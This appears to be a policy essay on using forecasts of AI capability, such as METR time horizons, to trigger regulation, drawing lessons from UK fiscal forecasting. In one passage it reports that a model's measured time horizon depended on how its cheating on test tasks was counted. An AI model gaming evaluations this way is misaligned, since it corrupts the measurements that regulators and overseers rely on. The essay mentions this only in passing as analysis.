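| 70% | £50 billion |
| 80% | About £85 billion |

The last row is a rough extension of the OBR's figures. Its fan chart implies a one-in-five chance of a deficit above about £70 billion, so the forecast balance would have to improve by about £70 billion to cut the chance of any deficit to one in five. That is about 2 per cent of GDP, and no chancellor is likely to raise taxes by that much just to make a deficit less likely.

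Headroom is better at protecting ministers from changes in the forecast. Since the pandemic, the OBR has revised its forecast of borrowing in the third year by an average of £18 billion, before counting new policies. If revisions follow a bell curve and go up as often as down, headroom of £15 billion has about a one-in-four chance of disappearing at the next forecast. The chance falls to about one in 11 with £30 billion, close to the average chancellors have kept since 2010, and to about one in 70 with £50 billion.

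Rachel Reeves left £9.9 billion of headroom against her fiscal rules after her first Budget as chancellor. Small changes in the OBR's forecasts then led the government to announce tax rises it had promised to avoid, according to City AM's *Labour peer tells Reeves not to use headroom as ‘piggy bank’*. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee wants the government to keep substantially larger buffers to allow for the OBR's unavoidable errors, Wired-Gov reports. The Future Governance Forum's *Written evidence* to the same committee recommends relying less on fixed numerical targets and more on judgement. Ministers would no longer have to change a Budget because of a £1 billion revision, but they would regain some of the discretion they have used to put off unpopular decisions.

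An AI rule could have the same fault. Suppose a government required extra safeguards once its official projection showed models reaching a 160-hour time horizon within a year. A projection that starts from November's 27 hours and uses a growth rate halfway between the two estimates gives 155 hours, so the rule would not apply. The rule would apply if forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time by two or three days. METR's change of tasks in January moved its estimate of the doubling time by 34 days.

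A graded rule would be less sensitive to that small revision. If the two growth rates mark the edges of an 80 per cent band, the chance of passing 160 hours within the year is about 47 per cent, and the revision would raise it to about 50. A government could ask developers for safety plans when the chance passes 10 per cent, outside testing at 30 per cent and full safeguards at 60 per cent. Companies would still argue about each boundary, but crossing any one of them would change their obligations less.

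### Measured or projected triggers?

A trigger is the value at which a rule takes effect. Ministers can tie it to a measurement, such as a model's test score, or to a projection of future scores.

Rules triggered by measured capabilities are less vulnerable to biased forecasts than rules triggered by projected ones. Euro-area governments had a reason to publish optimistic forecasts because the deficit limit applied to their plans. Developers would have a similar reason to understate their next model's projected abilities if a high projection brought expensive duties.

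But measurements can be ambiguous. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, so a rule triggered at 160 hours would also need to specify how to count cheating. Published measurements also arrive late. If developers use their best models internally for three months before release and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best internal model could already have a time horizon of 48 hours when the longest published one is 27 hours.

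Such delays matter most when the law allows action only at the last moment. Anthropic reportedly showed US lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026)). This would protect companies from officials who act on weak projections. But officials who have to wait until a catastrophe is imminent would not have time to build safeguards that take months.

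Some laws set thresholds by the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that level. This gives regulators earlier notice than a test of the finished model would. However, developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the capable models.

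Projections are good enough for steps that a government can easily reverse, such as hiring testers or drafting rules. Measurements are a better basis for duties that cost companies a lot, because a company that disputes a test result can ask for another test, while a disputed projection can't be checked until the date it forecasts.

### Preparing a year ahead

A rule triggered by measured capability still depends on a forecast if the response takes time. Suppose safeguards against AI that can do month-long (160-hour) tasks take a year to prepare, and a government starts preparing them in November 2026. At Kinniment and colleagues' growth rate, models would reach that level in about 9 months, so the safeguards would be about three months late. At the slower rate, models would take about 18 months, and the safeguards would be ready about six months early.

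To finish exactly on time, the government has to start when the time horizon reaches

160 / 2^(*L*/*D*) hours

where *L* is the preparation time and *D* the doubling time, both in months.

| Preparation time | Start at, if doubling every 3.6 months | Start at, if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 74 hours | 108 hours |
| 1 year | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 3 years | 9 minutes | 4.5 hours |

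To have a year to prepare, the government should have started at 16 hours if growth is fast, but should wait until 49 hours if growth is slow. The current record of 27 hours lies between the two. Anyone who writes a single number of hours into a rule therefore assumes a growth rate, whether or not they publish it.

Quicker preparation reduces the need for a good forecast. The later starting point is only about one and a half times the earlier one if preparation takes four months, but almost 30 times if it takes three years.

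Passing a law can use up much of the time available to prepare. Dario Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves faster than political institutions. He runs Anthropic and has an interest in what governments do, but he is right about most legislatures. A parliament could remove some of the delay by passing a law now whose powers take effect only when models reach a stated level. It would have to leave much of the detail to a regulator, since nobody has yet seen the systems the law is meant to control.

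People can also disagree about when to act because they disagree about how long preparation takes. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. If he is right, models have already passed any sensible starting point, as they have passed both figures in the table's last row. Someone who thinks a year is enough could accept the same forecast and still reasonably wait.

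### When being late costs more

The best trigger also depends on the relative costs of being late and early, which set how large a chance of being late officials should accept. Applying the same 80 per cent band to a year's preparation gives these triggers:

| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Acceptable chance of being late | Start preparing at |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 16 hours |
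| 3 times | 25% | 21 hours |
| The same | 50% | 28 hours |
| One-third | 75% | 37 hours |
| One-ninth | 90% | 49 hours |

A government that considers acting late three times as bad as acting early should therefore have started already, while one that considers them equally bad should start about now.

Nobody can measure precisely how much worse it is to start late than early, but a rough estimate is often enough. Ministers who think starting late is nine times as bad would start at 16 hours instead of 21. At the middle growth rate, models go from 16 to 21 hours in less than two months, so a threefold disagreement about this ratio changes the starting date by less than the uncertainty about growth does.

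The amount of evidence needed to justify a safeguard should depend on how much harm a wrong forecast could cause. Planning how hospitals would keep working during a cyberattack costs little and is useful even if AI progress slows. Blocking a model's release could deprive patients and businesses of something valuable, so regulators should have stronger evidence before they do it. They should accept weaker evidence if the release could cause severe and irreversible harm, because acting too late would then also be very damaging.

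Triggers are harder to apply when measurements are uncertain. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been below every trigger in the table or above them all. When acting late would do more harm than acting early, a regulator should act on a figure from the upper part of that range, and should say before the test which figure it will use.

### What publishers of projections should have to do

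A body that publishes official projections of AI capability should first state its assumptions, so that readers can find out later why a projection was wrong. For a projection of when models will reach 160 hours, it would need to name the set of tasks, the setup in which models attempt them and the rule for counting cheating. It would also need to state how much computing power it expects developers to use and which regulations it assumes will stay in force.

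The publisher of a capability projection should give a range as well as a central date and, for now, label the range as a judgement. It should also give each scenario a rough likelihood, which the UK government's AI scenarios lack. Even an estimate that a sharp slowdown has about a one in ten chance would help an official decide whether to go ahead with an expensive programme.

Each new edition of the forecast should explain why its central date has moved. If the date moves three months earlier, for example, the publisher might attribute one month to new test results, one and a half to a change in the test's tasks and half a month to a change of judgement (all invented figures). Without that breakdown, readers might mistake a change in the test for faster progress. Updates would have to come at least quarterly.

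An annual evaluation would be frequent enough to look for patterns in the errors. UK law already requires one from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Its latest evaluation separates the effects of shocks and later policies from errors that better models, data or assumptions could have prevented. It also identifies plain mistakes and explains how the OBR plans to improve its methods. A former OBR official told a UK parliamentary committee that the office devotes 60 pages a year to its mistakes.

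An AI forecaster could produce a similar document after its first year. The document should cover tests the forecaster has since dropped, because otherwise an embarrassing projection could go unreported. It should also examine any triggers based on the projections, since a forecast that was off by three months may have made one rule useless without affecting another.

The OBR publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers, their offices and special advisers. A body that forecasts AI capabilities should publish a similar log of its contacts with developers, who will know the most about the subject and have the most to gain from influencing the forecasts.

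The law should require these duties. British chancellors stopped publishing forecasts when they found them inconvenient, and a voluntary evaluation would be just as easy to stop after a bad year.

### Who should make the projections?

| Producer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory office | Ministers cannot choose its figures or cancel its evaluations | Parliament has to create it and give it access to companies' evidence |
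| Body run by ministries | It works closely with the officials who make policy | Ministers can influence what it studies and publishes |
| Expert panel | Governments can set one up quickly, and its members' disagreements suggest a range | Members may share a mistake or have ties to developers |
| Outside forecasters | They update quickly and many publish their scores | They see little of unreleased models and can stop at any time |
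| Developers | They know their own plans and unreleased models | They gain from figures that please investors or regulators |

The UK has chosen a body run by ministries, the AI Economics Institute, to study AI's economic effects. The institute's *Prospectus* describes it as a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It will collect evidence on how AI affects productivity, jobs and trade, and build models and scenarios of possible effects, including on the public finances. It also hopes to obtain private companies' data on how people use AI models.

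The institute warns that economists' existing models rely on untested assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how easily workers will change jobs. Better data on both could improve the OBR's forecasts and the institute's own work.

But the institute promises to publish only "selected analysis", and its prospectus doesn't commit it to scoring its past projections. Selection alone can create a bias. Suppose its analysts make three independent, unbiased projections of AI's boost to annual productivity growth, each with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If officials publish only the highest, it will be about 0.17 points too high on average, which is almost as large as the whole boost in the OBR's forecast.

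There is no sign that officials plan to do this, and the institute has good reasons to keep some policy advice confidential. It could still record every projection on the day its analysts finish it, then publish the full list a few years later with the actual outcomes. The institute would remain useful to ministers in the meantime, and outsiders could eventually check whether the projections it had published earlier were a fair sample.

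Developers have the evidence that outsiders most need, but giving outsiders access to it does not guarantee that the public will see it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the study from November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

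That is better than an assessment with hidden redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have reached a different conclusion. A statutory office could show the full evidence to a second team under the same confidentiality rules. It could also publish the evidence after a year or two, when competitors could probably make little use of it.

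The body that makes the projections should not also measure the results. The OBR forecasts borrowing and the Office for National Statistics records it, so the OBR cannot improve its forecasting record by changing the recorded figures. In the UK, the AI Security Institute could keep testing models while a separate statutory office made the projections, using an expert panel for judgements and outside forecasters for comparison. Chile's panels are a precedent for giving experts one narrow question, though they are weak evidence that experts remove bias.

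### What existing rules require

The EU comes closest to requiring forecasts of AI capability. Its general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, companies that sign it define risk tiers, many of them based on what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and should explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

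These estimates have several of the features a good official forecast needs. But each company estimates only its own progress and has some freedom to define its own tiers, so regulators cannot easily combine the dates into a forecast for the whole industry. The code also requires companies to review whether their safety frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them. That review is different from comparing last year's dates with what happened, which would show whether a company's estimates deserve trust.

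California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Incident reports help regulators learn from harm after it occurs, and safety frameworks show how a company intends to prevent it, but neither gives regulators an estimate of when the next dangerous capability will arrive.

### What Amodei's proposals would add

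*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for US legislation on the most advanced models. Newsweek's article on them, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), mentions no duty to publish forecasts, but two of the principles could still produce a good forecasting record.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. When training begins, nobody can test the finished model, so the company has to predict what the model will be able to do. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would then have to test the model. If the law also required companies to predict, before training, how the model would score on a few named tests, regulators could compare each prediction with the actual result.

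If five companies each trained four such models a year (invented but plausible figures), they would produce 20 scored predictions. The errors would not be independent, but regulators would still learn much faster than from a single industry-wide forecast each year. Testers would have to keep the questions secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants to keep companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. That liability could make companies reluctant to write down an alarming prediction, because a victim's lawyer might later use it to argue that they knew about the danger. Fixed numerical questions would leave them less room to be vague.

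The third principle would give evaluators inside the companies roughly the same access as employees. They could see internal models before release, which would reduce the delay in measured triggers. Lawmakers would also need to decide what the evaluators may publish, as METR's experience at Anthropic shows.

The fourth principle is a speed limit, to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. One form would be a waiting period before developers could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Its advantage is that nobody needs to forecast when a danger will arrive. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry.

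Estimating the wait's effect does require a forecast. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact number of days deserves little weight because it comes from one model of events that nobody has observed. The reason for the small effect is more convincing, and it suggests that a short wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei has hoped for.

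Under the last principle, legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry. Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows how this would work. Without an agreed unit of AI capability, a law could only cap growth in some particular measure. A cap on time horizons would push developers to slow progress on METR's tasks, but perhaps not on anything that matters more.

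### Could governments rely on resilience instead?

If forecasts are this unreliable, governments might do better to prepare society for many kinds of AI harm and worry less about when each will come. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt controlling them will be enough. They also think people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, which limits how fast AI's effects arrive.

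*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that many approaches to AI risk focus on identifying harmful capabilities and changing how companies develop and release AI. It proposes a repeated cycle through which society could adapt to AI, and argues that getting better at this cycle builds resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for resilience over restrictions on what companies may release, because such restrictions have serious drawbacks.

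The strongest argument for resilience is that much of it is useful whichever forecast is right. A hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent. Quick recovery also limits the damage if other safeguards come late, so ministers can manage with a less accurate forecast.

But slow adoption may provide less time than supporters of this view hope. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI adoption lags decades behind invention in many high-stakes uses, largely because of safety. For example, one hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of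 US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. Attackers can also adopt new models without waiting for safety reviews.

The Knight First Amendment Institute acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. If nobody can say when the danger will arrive, a minister can always find something more urgent to fund. An estimated date, even with a wide range, makes it harder to put the work off for another year.

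Kapoor and colleagues want early warnings of AI's effects, and plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do long, open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These tests could give forecasters the outturns they need for the messier work that METR's time horizons do not cover.

Even a general reserve requires a decision about its size. The House of Lords committee's case for more headroom rests on the OBR's past errors, because a chancellor who knew nothing about them could not judge whether to hold £15 billion or £50 billion. Similarly, a health service that keeps spare staff and equipment for cyberattacks has to estimate how many attacks it might face at once, and how soon.

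Dates matter most when there is more work than anyone can do immediately. Under AISI's two estimates of growth in AI's hacking ability, a minister had either two years or about fourteen months to secure hospital networks. If the work takes eighteen months, the health service can meet the two-year deadline at its normal pace. With only fourteen months, it would finish about four months late, so it should secure the most exposed hospitals first and consider paying for extra engineers.
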